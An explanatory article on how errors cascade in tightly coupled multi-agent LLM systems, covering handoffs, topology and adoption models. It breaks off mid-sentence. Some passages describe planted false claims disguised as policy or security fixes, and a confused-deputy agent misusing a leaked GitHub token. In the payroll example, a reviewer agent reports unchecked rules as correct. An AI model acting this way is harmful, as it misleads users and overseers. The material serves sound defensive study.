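# Cascading failures in tightly coupled AI agent systems: handoffs, replanning and trust between agents

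## What is a tightly coupled agent system, and why do its failures spread?

In a cascading failure, or cascade, a fault in one part of a system causes faults in other parts. Cascades occur in power grids, computer networks and banks, and more recently in multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs divide a task among themselves. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most of today's agents choose their actions using a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting the next word. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of such an agent as scaffolding, which is ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back to the model and keeps a memory.

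Each agent in a group works from what the others report. The system is tightly coupled when this dependence leaves so little slack that whatever happens in one part quickly affects the rest. One agent's mistake can then cause the whole system to fail, which is why Reid and colleagues warn that testing each agent separately cannot establish that the group is safe.

### Four agents and an orchestrator

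Suppose a company wants its payroll software to calculate overtime pay, and gives the job to four agents. A planner drafts the plan, which is an ordered list of steps, a researcher looks up the legal rule, a coder writes the function and a reviewer tests it. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, divides the task, assigns the parts and revises the plan. A handoff is the transfer of a piece of work, and responsibility for it, from one agent to another. All the agents read a shared context, a running record of the request, the plan and the results so far.

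Suppose the researcher finds an outdated page and notes that overtime begins after 40 hours a week, when under current law it begins after 38. The coder writes 40 into the function. The reviewer bases its test cases on the same note, including one in which a 39-hour week earns no overtime, so every test passes. The orchestrator marks the job as done, and the company starts underpaying people.

The researcher's 40 is a silent fault, meaning a well-formed output that is wrong but carries no error signal. If the web search had timed out instead, that would have been a visible fault, which comes with a signal such as an error code. Software engineers have many ways to handle visible faults, such as retries, alarms and fallbacks, but a silent fault triggers none of them.

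Visible faults can also turn into silent ones. Arize's *What Are Cascading Failures?*, a guide from a vendor of monitoring software, advises engineers tracing a cascade to check whether a tool returned an error that the model then presented as content. A search that fails with "access denied" might reach the coder as "no special overtime rule applies". The guide also suggests finding where a cascade began by looking for the earliest output that is wrong *given its input*. By that test, the cascade didn't begin with the coder, because it wrote 40 as the note specified.

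Passing even sound tests is weak evidence that code has no silent faults. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agent-written code that passes its tests but contains security holes. In its sample, multi-agent systems more often introduced new holes, which fits with their generating more material, while single agents more often wrote incomplete defences. Incomplete defences had the highest mean risk score, 17.7, against 10.7 for omitted defences and 8.0 for newly introduced holes. Location may explain much of the difference, since 33 of the 36 incomplete defences were in input handling.

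A system's topology is the pattern of which agents receive output from which others. In a chain, the planner passes its work to the researcher, the researcher to the coder, and the coder to the reviewer. With these three links, a planner's error takes three handoffs to reach the reviewer. In a star, the four agents exchange messages only with a central orchestrator, so any of them is two handoffs from any other. In a mesh, all four exchange messages directly over six links, so each is one handoff from every other.

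Each shape has its own weak point. In the star it is the hub: Reid and colleagues note that an orchestrator's poor decisions affect every agent below it, and that those agents generally can't see the full task. They consider loosely organised groups with a lot of cross-talk, which are close to a mesh, especially prone to groupthink and to reinforcing one another's fabrications. A shared context blurs the distinction, because a line that one agent writes there reaches all the others at once, whatever the diagram looks like. (Short paths don't settle how far an error actually travels, since a recipient may reject it. That takes measurement.)

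### Perrow's two dimensions

The idea of tight coupling comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article that condenses his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorts systems along two dimensions.

One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned. Perrow's signs of it include common-mode connections (several parts depend on the same thing), feedback loops, controls that interact, and operators who learn the state of the system only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. An assembly line is linear, since a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures interacted.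 Operators would have handled any one of them easily, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

The other dimension is tight coupling. A review of *Normal Accidents* on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started. Perrow lists six features of tight coupling, and each has a counterpart in the payroll example.

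| Tight coupling, after Perrow | In the payroll system |
|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Synchronous calls: the orchestrator halts until the researcher answers, and a late answer ends the run |
| The order of steps is fixed | The coder cannot start before the researcher's note exists |
| Only one method reaches the goal | One search tool and one legal database |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | A fixed computing budget, and a nearly full context window (the limited text a model can take in at once) |
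| Buffers exist only where a designer put them | The note enters the shared context immediately, with no holding area for checks |
| Substitutes exist only where a designer put them | No spare researcher, and a spare on the same model might make the same mistake |

Perrow treats coupling and complexity as separate dimensions. A dam, for example, is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and there is time to retract a bad decision. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue instead that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. Their view seems closer to the truth for agents, because a shared context couples them tightly and also gives every pair a path for affecting each other that no one designed.

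Perrow's scheme puts the payroll system, run as a strict chain, in the same category as the dam. One component fails and causes others to fail. Perrow would call this a component failure accident and reserve "system accident" for the unforeseen interaction of several failures. So a good deal of what people call cascading failure in agent systems is simpler than Three Mile Island. But the complexity is easy to add. The system has a common-mode connection if all the agents run on one model, a feedback loop if the reviewer's comments go back to the coder, and indirect information if the orchestrator learns about progress only from the agents' own reports.

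Perrow focuses on failures, but Dulac and colleagues add that components can interact unsafely even when they all work as intended. If the researcher is told to provide hours per fortnight but the coder's instructions are written for hours per week, each agent can do its job properly and the function will still be wrong.

The orchestrator also faces a dilemma that Perrow found in risky organisations. Tightly coupled processes need central decisions because they move fast and only the top has a view of the whole, but complex ones need local decisions because only the people near a small failure can make sense of it. In the example, the orchestrator has the whole plan but has never seen the outdated web page, while the researcher has seen the page but may not know that a payroll depends on it.

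Tight coupling is a choice of design and does not follow from using language models. If the same four agents worked overnight, and a person read the researcher's note the next morning before the coder started, they would be much more loosely coupled. Air traffic control is safe, on the account of Dulac and colleagues, because its designers deliberately decoupled it: they split the airspace into sectors, restricted the handoffs between them, and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake in time. (Perrow doubted that anyone could design such accidents out of systems that stay both complex and tightly coupled, and Dulac and colleagues think him too pessimistic.)

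### Why an agent cascade looks different from a blackout

When a line in a power grid fails, its current shifts to neighbouring lines and pushes some of them beyond their capacity. When those fail, they shift a larger load onto the remaining lines. Operators can measure an overload and see which lines are out of service, and they can sometimes stop the cascade by disconnecting part of the grid.

Agent cascades usually spread claims, instructions or changed plans. Copying a claim uses nothing up, so no part of the system gets overloaded or stops. The researcher still answers promptly and fluently, and the coder's program runs. Disconnecting the researcher at that point would achieve little, because the wrong figure is already in the code and the tests.

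Reid and colleagues trace this to two traits of language models. First, their abilities are uneven in ways that people don't expect. An agent might summarise the market trends in a financial report flawlessly but be unable to read its graphs reliably. Second, a receiving agent typically accepts a dubious figure that a human colleague might question, and uses it as a premise for its own work. The agent has then adopted the figure rather than merely repeated it, because its next output depends on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes errors passing unnoticed from one agent to the next, often with broader consequences at each step. It gives another cause as well, which is that agents tend to lose track of the system's overall objective, so the final result frequently goes unchecked against it.

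Agent systems can also have load cascades. Arize points out that retrying a call whose arguments were wrong can exhaust a quota that other sessions need. This kind of cascade is closer to a blackout, and existing monitoring is much better suited to it.

### Multiplying reliabilities

The simplest quantitative argument for worry is a multiplication. Say the payroll task takes five steps (plan, research, code, review, final report) and each step comes out right 95% of the time. Then the probability that all five are right is

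$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774,$$

so about 77% of runs finish without an error. With ten steps the figure is 60%, and with twenty it is 36%. To get five steps back up to 95% overall, each one would have to reach about 99%.

This assumes that errors are independent, that nobody corrects them, and that any error is fatal. Each assumption can be false, and they don't all bias the answer in the same direction.

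The steps may not fail independently. Reid and colleagues expect agents that use similar models to fail on the same inputs, which they call monoculture collapse. If so, their errors are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs succeed. With five steps that each fail in one run in twenty, 95% of runs succeed if the steps always fail together, but only 75% do if no two ever fail in the same run.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents on the same model are less able to correct an erroneous input. To illustrate with invented catch rates, suppose a run has five steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and a check after every step catches four errors out of five. The remaining error rate is 1% per step, and about 95% of runs succeed. If the checker uses the same model as the agent it checks, and therefore catches only one error in five, the remaining rate is 4% and about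 82% of runs succeed. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that votes among agents can also remove individual errors, though this too depends on how similar the voters are.

Not every error is fatal. A misspelt comment in the code does no harm, while the error in the 40-hour threshold ruins everything after it. Another, unstated assumption is that reliability stays at 95% throughout. Reid and colleagues report that performance can degrade as an interaction gets longer and the context window fills, which would make late steps less reliable than early ones.

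The bigger problem with the multiplication is that it gives the same result whether or not the agents are coupled. If five unrelated reports each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is again 77%, and the average number of wrong reports is 0.25. If the five form a chain in which an error spoils every later output, the average number of spoiled outputs nearly triples, to 0.70, although each agent is as reliable as before.

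### What spreads, and by which route

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) lists "Cascading Failures" as the eighth item (ASI08) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, gives a definition from the release candidate, in which either an error or a hostile act spreads from agent to agent, "amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions".

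OWASP's definition of cascading failures covers how a fault spreads, while its other entries cover where faults originate. Adversa AI, a security vendor, quotes OWASP as focusing on "the propagation and amplification of faults". Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training page from another vendor, says that trouble confined to one compromised agent or input belongs under a different heading, such as poisoned memory or spoofed messages. SC Media reports that the symptoms listed in the OWASP text include rapid propagation and spread from one customer's system to another's. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented agent failures, applies much the same rule and allows a record to have one code for how an incident began and another for how it spread. Of its 451 records within OWASP's scope, 350 have more than one code.

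*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that announced the list, names a particular case for six of the ten entries. For cascading failures (ASI08), it gives only a general line about false signals in automated pipelines.

OWASP's definition also doesn't distinguish between the things that can spread, though they need very different defences. The payroll example is a cascade of content, in which a false statement passes from agent to agent and every output that relies on it is wrong. Checking the facts early enough would stop it.

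In a cascade through plans, a report leads an orchestrator or another agent to change what all the agents do next. Sotiropoulos sketches an example in automated cyber defence. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, the agents downstream accept the alert as authoritative, and their automated playbooks shut down services and isolate networks. The false alert starts the cascade, but the change of plan causes the outage, and each defence agent may have carried out its part of the response correctly.

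The third way failures spread is through authority. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the site where a company keeps its code. During a handoff, the token leaks to an orchestrating agent that should have fewer rights. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and it uses the inherited token to delete a private repository or make it public. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that exercises its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Checking facts at the handoff might not catch this failure, because every statement the agents exchanged may have been true and the plan may never have changed.

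## How far does one agent's error travel?

In the payroll example, the researcher's wrong threshold reached the orchestrator because no agent along the way had a reason to reject it. If the coder's model had included the current law, the error might have stopped after one handoff. So an error's reach depends on how likely each recipient is to adopt it and on the number of recipients, including indirect ones. Several research groups have measured this, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, a single false claim usually ended up in every agent's work, while in another the errors shrank at each handoff.

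### A model of adoption

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows one false claim through a group of agents that exchange messages in rounds. The paper counts an agent as having adopted the claim if its output implies the claim, or if the output's conclusion would no longer hold with the claim deleted from what the agent had read. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it doesn't count.

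Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$. The probability for the next round is

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim. In each round, such an agent drops the claim with probability $\delta$, through self-correction, an outside check or forgetting, and keeps it with probability $1-\delta$.

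The second term covers agents that don't hold the claim yet, so it starts with $1-s_i(t)$. Inside the bracket, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the probability that reading one wrong agent makes the reader adopt the claim in that round. So $\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)$ is the chance that $j$ holds the claim and passes it to $i$, and one minus this is the chance that it doesn't. The model treats the links as independent, so the product over all $j$ is the chance that no agent passes the claim to $i$, and one minus the product is the chance that at least one does. With $\beta = 0.37$, an agent adopts the claim with probability 0.37 if it reads one wrong agent, 0.60 if it reads two and 0.75 if it reads three.

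Take a mesh of four agents with $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$, where one agent starts out wrong. After one round, that agent still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the others has adopted it with probability 0.37. In the second round the others also start to influence one another, and each of them reaches

$$0.975\times0.37 + 0.63\,\bigl[1-(1-0.37\times0.975)(1-0.37\times0.37)^2\bigr] \approx 0.69.$$

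| Round | The agent that began wrong | Each of the other three | Average adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

If the agents keep talking, the average levels off at about 0.97. It stays below 1 because in every round a few agents drop the claim, and the others soon persuade them again.

Xie and colleagues fitted the values 0.37 and 0.025 to a mesh of five agents, and these values should be treated with caution. The "claim" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the codeword exactly. This measures repetition rather than reliance on a false premise. $\delta$ is also hard to interpret, because a meaningless codeword isn't wrong and gives agents no reason to correct it. The fitted curve has only five rounds, which leaves four comparisons for two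 free parameters, so many growth models would probably fit it. When Xie and colleagues refitted the model to logs of real false claims, the mean squared error rose from below 0.005 to 0.029, which corresponds to a typical error of 17 percentage points.

### When a small error grows

While adoption is still rare, the model simplifies. Nearly every agent is free to adopt the claim, so $1-s_i(t)$ is close to 1. The chance that at least one link succeeds is also close to the sum of the separate chances, because two links seldom succeed together. Writing all the probabilities as one vector $\mathbf{s}$ and all the links as a matrix $A$ gives

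$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t).$$

Repeated multiplication by this matrix eventually scales the vector by a constant factor per round, $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$, where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of $A$. Adoption grows if the factor exceeds 1, which means if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

The spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, is the average factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra step. In a mesh of four agents, a message can go to any of the other three at each step, so each extra step triples the number of routes and $\rho(A)=3$. In a star with a hub and three workers, the hub can send a message to any worker, but a worker can only send it back to the hub. The number of routes therefore triples every two steps, which is a factor of $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$ per step.

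For the mesh above, $\beta\rho(A)$ is 1.11 and $\delta$ is 0.025, so the condition holds easily and the growth factor is 2.085. This matches the first round, in which average adoption rose from 0.25 to 0.52. In the second round, the same factor would give an average of 1.09, or 109% of the agents. The approximation is no longer valid by then because agents that already hold the claim can't adopt it again. The condition therefore shows whether adoption grows at first, but not how far the claim eventually spreads.

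The growth condition, $\beta\rho(A)>\delta$, fails outright on a one-way chain. A chain of planner, researcher, coder and reviewer has three routes of one step, two of two steps and one of three steps. Because no route is longer than three steps, $\rho(A)=0$, and $\beta\rho(A)$ can't exceed any positive $\delta$ even if every agent believes everything it reads. Under this condition, no error ever grows in a chain.

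The chain that Xie and colleagues used for their fit is of this kind. Each of its five agents reads only the one before it, with no links back, yet coverage reached 0.92 by the fifth round. The full equation also produces this kind of spread. If the planner in the four-agent chain starts out wrong, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ have the values fitted to the five-agent chain (0.92 and 0.005), average adoption is 0.48 after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.93 after three. The condition is still right about the very long run. Once the planner drops the claim, there is no agent upstream to persuade it again, so the error would eventually disappear from the chain, starting with the planner. But with $\delta=0.005$, the planner needs about 140 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having dropped the claim, and the payroll job ends after three handoffs.

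The condition can also mislead by predicting growth when an error barely spreads. Xie and colleagues tested a star network with their strictest defence, which checks individual claims before passing them on. They estimated that $\beta\rho(A)$ still exceeded $\delta$, which predicts growth, but in the few rounds of an actual run coverage reached only 0.04, against 0.80 without the defence. They describe the indicator as a heuristic for early analysis and not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right. For short jobs, estimating how far an error will spread before the job ends is more useful.

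### Adding up the routes

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) model how errors spread between agents, using REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). They run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and have another language model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The scores range from 0 to 1 and cover differences in factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task. From many such pairs, they estimate how much of an upstream difference gets into each agent's input, and how much of a difference in its input gets into its output.

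The predicted effect on the final answer is then

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = C\,\bigl(I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L\bigr)\,M B\,\mathbf{z}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the planted difference, $B$ feeds it into the inputs of the agents that receive it, and $M$ turns differences in inputs into differences in outputs. $W$ carries differences from one agent's output to the next agent's output, and $C$ picks out the final answer. The power $W^k$ gives the combined effect of all routes with exactly $k$ handoffs. The longest route in a finished run has some length $L$, so every power above $W^L$ is zero and the sum ends there. A chain needs no special treatment, because the formula doesn't depend on what would happen after infinitely many rounds. If agents go back and forth, REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate point in the network, which turns a loop into a longer one-way graph.

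Suppose the researcher's note differs from the correct one by 0.5, the coder passes on 80% of any difference in its input, and the reviewer passes on 50%. (These numbers are invented.) If the reviewer reads only the code, the difference in its report is $0.5\times0.8\times0.5=0.20$. If the reviewer also reads the note in the shared context, a second route adds $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, for a total of 0.45. Reading the note as well more than doubles the effect, even though the coder and reviewer pass on the same percentages as before.

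Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows: sequential, parallel voting, debate, hierarchical, feedback over a fixed number of rounds, and mesh. The agents ran on three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. The main tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. They used REPA to predict which conditions would let the planted error affect the answer most. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, averaged over the three models. (A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Direct regression, which learns to map the planted error straight to the final answer without modeling the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47.

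REPA is good at ranking conditions by how badly an error will spread, but it predicts the size of the effects only slightly better than direct regression. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26 for regression. Part of its lead in ranking may come from information that the regression can't use, because REPA takes into account which agent received the error, while the regression fits one map for all the places in a workflow where the error could enter.

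In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the mean rank correlation across ten settings (HotpotQA, two similar question sets and seven knowledge domains such as photosynthesis and blockchain) was 0.81, but individual settings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A language model also produced the scores. Yu and colleagues checked this model against two stronger ones and found good agreement on factual errors (0.87) and weaker agreement on hallucinations (0.60), but they note that this check doesn't validate the earlier measurements on which the prediction results depend.

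In the same experiments, Yu and colleagues put the error into the input that all the agents shared, which was a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the workflows, and the mesh on the 14-billion-parameter model went from 38% correct to 8%. When they gave the error to a single agent instead, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points, so in these tests an error that started with one agent mostly didn't reach the final answer.

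### What planted claims did

Xie and colleagues got a much more alarming result when they tested six widely used frameworks for building agent systems. They planted one false claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and counted how many of the three or four agents in each team came to rely on it. All of them did in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Several of the teams had an agent to review the work, and it adopted the claim too.

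The shape of the network mostly affected the timing of the spread. In the chains, coverage rose one agent at a time. In the stars, it jumped as soon as the hub adopted the claim. LangGraph, one of the stars, reached high coverage by the second message step. The meshes saturated within three steps.

In the star topologies, the claim reached 100% in both frameworks when planted in the hub, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when planted in a worker. One wrong agent in a team of four would already be 25%, so either the worker often failed to pass the claim on, or these rates count something other than the share of agents. A worker's claim can reach the other workers only through the hub, which usually didn't relay it.

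Xie and colleagues also measured how much erroneous material had built up by the time of a correction, counted in "polluted rounds". They found 1.0 polluted rounds for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6, and interpreted the rise as growing resistance to correction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure counts what the agents produced before the correction, which can only increase while an error persists. The figures show that a later correction has more to clean up, but not that it is more likely to fail.

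How the false claim was planted affects how to interpret these results. In these tests, Xie and colleagues wrote it into one agent's system instructions, which come from the developer and which an agent normally treats as authoritative. That agent therefore firmly believed the claim from the start, and the experiment measured what happened next. In a separate set of tests, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether the final product relied on it. The claim died out in nearly every setting, with the main exception of one chain on mathematical problems, where it survived in 47% of runs. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it survived in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework but one. The networks were the same in all these tests, so topology can't explain the difference, and in the model the change in wording corresponds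 to a change in $\beta$.

### A chain in which errors shrank

In the main experiment of *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured errors that language models made on their own, without planting any. They asked one model to write about one of ten topics, such as DNA, vaccines or the Roman Empire. A second model then refined the answer, and in half of the runs a third model refined it again. They split each of the 1,250 answers into single factual claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), partly by comparing it with reference facts and partly by asking another model to judge it. An answer's hallucination score is the average of its claims' scores.

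This score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 along the three-agent chains. Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next and found that 35% were corrected, 19% moved closer to the facts, 21% kept their error and 7% got worse. Another 11% disappeared from the text.

The lower score may not be pure improvement, partly because some claims disappeared. An agent can lower its average by deleting doubtful claims without learning anything, and it sometimes deletes true ones too. Factual accuracy, which Jamshidi and colleagues scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the same chains.

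The main runs also seem to have used the models in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The published averages imply this, because GPT-5.3's overall score equals the first agents' average, and LLaMA's equals the third agents' to six decimal places. So part of the fall might occur because the last model hallucinates less than the first, regardless of its input.

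A smaller experiment with six different orders helps to separate the effect of having earlier drafts to work on from the effect of which model goes last. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was between 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first. When LLaMA went last, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271. As a rough estimate, a little over half of the fall comes from having earlier drafts, and the rest from which model goes last. Errors did shrink along these chains, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

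Jamshidi and colleagues describe the process with a simpler equation than the adoption model. In its basic form, each agent's hallucination score is a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous agent's score, plus a constant that reflects how unclear the original prompt was, plus noise. If $\alpha$ is below 1, adding agents can lower the score only to a floor that depends on the prompt. The equation also implies that each agent lowers the score by less than the one before, but the published averages drop by about 0.071 at the first handoff and 0.079 at the second. A fixed $\alpha$ below 1 can't produce a larger second drop, though using a different model at each step could.

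### Why the two results can both be right

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of error. A model trained on many texts about photosynthesis can detect a wrong statement about it without looking anything up, but no model can tell from general knowledge that a notice about a company's data source is out of date. The payroll threshold falls between these cases. If the law changed long ago, the coder's model may have learned the right figure, but if it changed last month, the researcher's note is probably the coder's only source.

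The errors also entered differently. An agent that receives an ordinary draft, like those in *Hallucination Cascade*, is meant to improve it and is free to change it. In *From Spark to Fire*, the first agent received the claim as an instruction, then presented it to the others as part of the job.

Finally, the two studies measured different things, and both measures can be accurate for the same run. Suppose a first draft contains ten claims, four of them false, and later agents correct three of the four. If each false claim scores 1 and each true one scores 0, the average hallucination score falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a large improvement. But if every agent has adopted the remaining false claim, its coverage is 100%. If that claim is the overtime threshold, the company still underpays people. An average over claims can hide a serious error like this one, and coverage of a single hand-picked claim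 doesn't show how many other errors were corrected.

In terms of the adoption model, the studies mostly disagree about $\delta$. *From Spark to Fire* fits the model to real false claims and gets values between 0 and 0.02, while *Hallucination Cascade* found that about 35% of claims were corrected at each handoff. The two measures differ slightly, because $\delta$ describes an agent dropping a claim it had adopted, while the 35% describes the next agent changing the text. If we nevertheless set $\delta$ to 0.35 in the four-agent mesh, average adoption levels off at about 0.60 instead of 0.97. Even with this much correction, more than half of the agents remain wrong on average, because those that have dropped the claim keep reading it from those that haven't. In a chain that runs only once, a corrected claim usually stays corrected, since the agents that still hold it are upstream and have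 finished their work.

Limited evidence suggests that better models do not raise $\delta$ and may lower it. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models agreed almost completely and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the largest Qwen model was the most accurate before they planted any errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong.

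### When a hub filters and when it broadcasts

The evidence suggests that a star can be the safest or the most dangerous arrangement, depending on whether the error starts in a worker or in the hub. The adoption model accounts for only part of this difference. For a star with three workers, it implies that a claim planted in the hub drives early growth about 1.7 times as strongly as one planted in a worker, but the measured ratios were 10.3 for LangGraph and 6.3 for CrewAI.

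The likely reason for the gap is that the model uses the same $\beta$ for every link. Workers treat what the hub sends as an assignment, while the hub treats what workers send as material to assess. It makes sense to separate the two, with $\beta_{\text{up}}$ for messages from a worker to the hub and $\beta_{\text{down}}$ for messages from the hub to a worker. For a star with $m$ workers, the growth condition then becomes

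$$\sqrt{m\,\beta_{\text{up}}\,\beta_{\text{down}}} > \delta.$$

A hub filters errors when $\beta_{\text{up}}$ is small and broadcasts them when $\beta_{\text{down}}$ is large, and it can easily do both. Suppose three workers always believe the hub ($\beta_{\text{down}} = 1$), and the hub believes a wrong worker one time in ten ($\beta_{\text{up}} = 0.1$). The left side is about 0.55, so errors would spread in a long conversation. But over three rounds, the hub has only about a 27% chance of believing a single wrong worker, while the hub's own error reaches every worker in the first round.

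The best-known figures in favour of a hub come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations, all with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams whose members worked separately and only pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the coordinator's position as a bottleneck, where it can catch errors before combining the results.

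Agents that never read each other's work can't mislead each other, so the 17.2 must reflect unchecked mistakes that went straight into the final result, rather than a cascade in the usual sense. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple theory of this situation, in which $n$ agents each get their part wrong independently with probability $p$, and one wrong part spoils the whole. The team fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$, so it can't fail more than $n$ times as often as a single agent. If a hub catches a share $d$ of the errors, the limit falls to $n(1-d)$.

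If four workers are each wrong 5% of the time, a team without a hub fails in 18.5% of runs, 3.7 times the rate of one worker. The ratio between the two measured factors, 17.2 and 4.4, is 3.9. If that ratio reflects only the hub's checking, and errors are rare, the hub must catch about 74% of them. This would bring the four-worker team's failure rate back down to about 5%.

This theory doesn't fit the measurements very well, though. If the factor of 17.2 meant how much more often a team fails than a single agent, the team would need at least 18 agents. Kim and colleagues call their factors "trace-level", which suggests that they count errors in the record of a run rather than failed runs. The ratio between the two factors is therefore easier to interpret than either factor alone. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also leaves out the hub's own errors, which are the ones that spread to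 every agent in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

A team that amplifies errors less doesn't always do better work. Kim and colleagues found that central coordination raised performance by 81% over a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. They attributed this to coordination using up the computing budget that the agents needed for reasoning.

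Whether a hub filters errors also depends on what it can check. It can detect that two workers' figures disagree or that a calculation is wrong. But if all the workers have read the same outdated page, their figures agree and the hub can't detect the error. The estimate of 74% also fails in this case, because it assumes that errors are independent.

Two agent systems with the same star layout can differ widely in how often an error reaches the final product. Xie and colleagues tested LangGraph and CrewAI, each with a hub and three workers. When they disguised a false claim as policy or as a security fix, it ended up in the final product in at least 98% of LangGraph runs but in only 32% to 52% of CrewAI runs. LangGraph's supervisor mainly picks the next worker and adds each result to the shared state, while CrewAI's manager also validates the workers' contributions before issuing new directives.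 That difference may explain the gap, though the experiment didn't isolate it.

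## What is lost when one agent hands work to another?

The error in the payroll example began with an outdated web page, but an error can also begin in a handoff. This happens when the sender knows something the receiver needs but omits it, garbles it or states it too confidently. Once the receiver adopts the error, it spreads like any other.

### What a complete handoff contains

A complete handoff has seven parts: the goal, the constraints, the current state of the work, the evidence, the uncertainty, the receiver's authority, and the open questions with the name of whoever should decide each one. Suppose that this time the researcher has some doubts about the 40-hour threshold. It sends the coder this message:

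> Please write the overtime function for hourly staff. Overtime starts after 40 hours a week. Leave the code for salaried staff alone. You can edit the test copy of the payroll software but not the live one.

| Part | What the researcher knows | In the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The company needs an overtime function for hourly staff | Yes |
| Constraints | The code for salaried staff must stay as it is | Yes |
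| Current state | The search for the weekly threshold has ended, with 40 hours as the answer | Yes |
| Evidence | The figure comes from one web page, last updated six years ago | No |
| Uncertainty | A newer forum post mentions 38 hours | No |
| Authority | The coder may edit the test copy only | Yes |
| Open questions | The payroll manager has to decide whether public holidays count towards the 40 hours | No |

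The coder needs a rule for public holidays to add up a week's hours. It finds none in the message, so it picks one and records it in a comment: "Overtime starts after 40 hours worked; public holidays don't count." The reviewer takes the comment as the specification. It tests a week with one public holiday, finds that the result matches the comment, and reports that the overtime rules are correct. A figure that the researcher doubted and a rule that the coder made up now look equally reliable, and the payroll manager never learns that there was a decision to make.

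*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists four kinds of communication failure. In one, as with the holiday rule, the sender omits something important and the receiver fills the gap wrongly when it could have asked. In the others, the sender gives wrong information, the receiver misreads correct information, or an agent acts differently from the reasoning it gave to others.

The researcher could avoid omissions by forwarding everything it has read, but models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a way to express this trade-off. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the next agent succeeds if it starts from the sender's full workspace, and $p_M$ the probability if it starts from a summary. If we ignore the effect of context length, the handoff tax is

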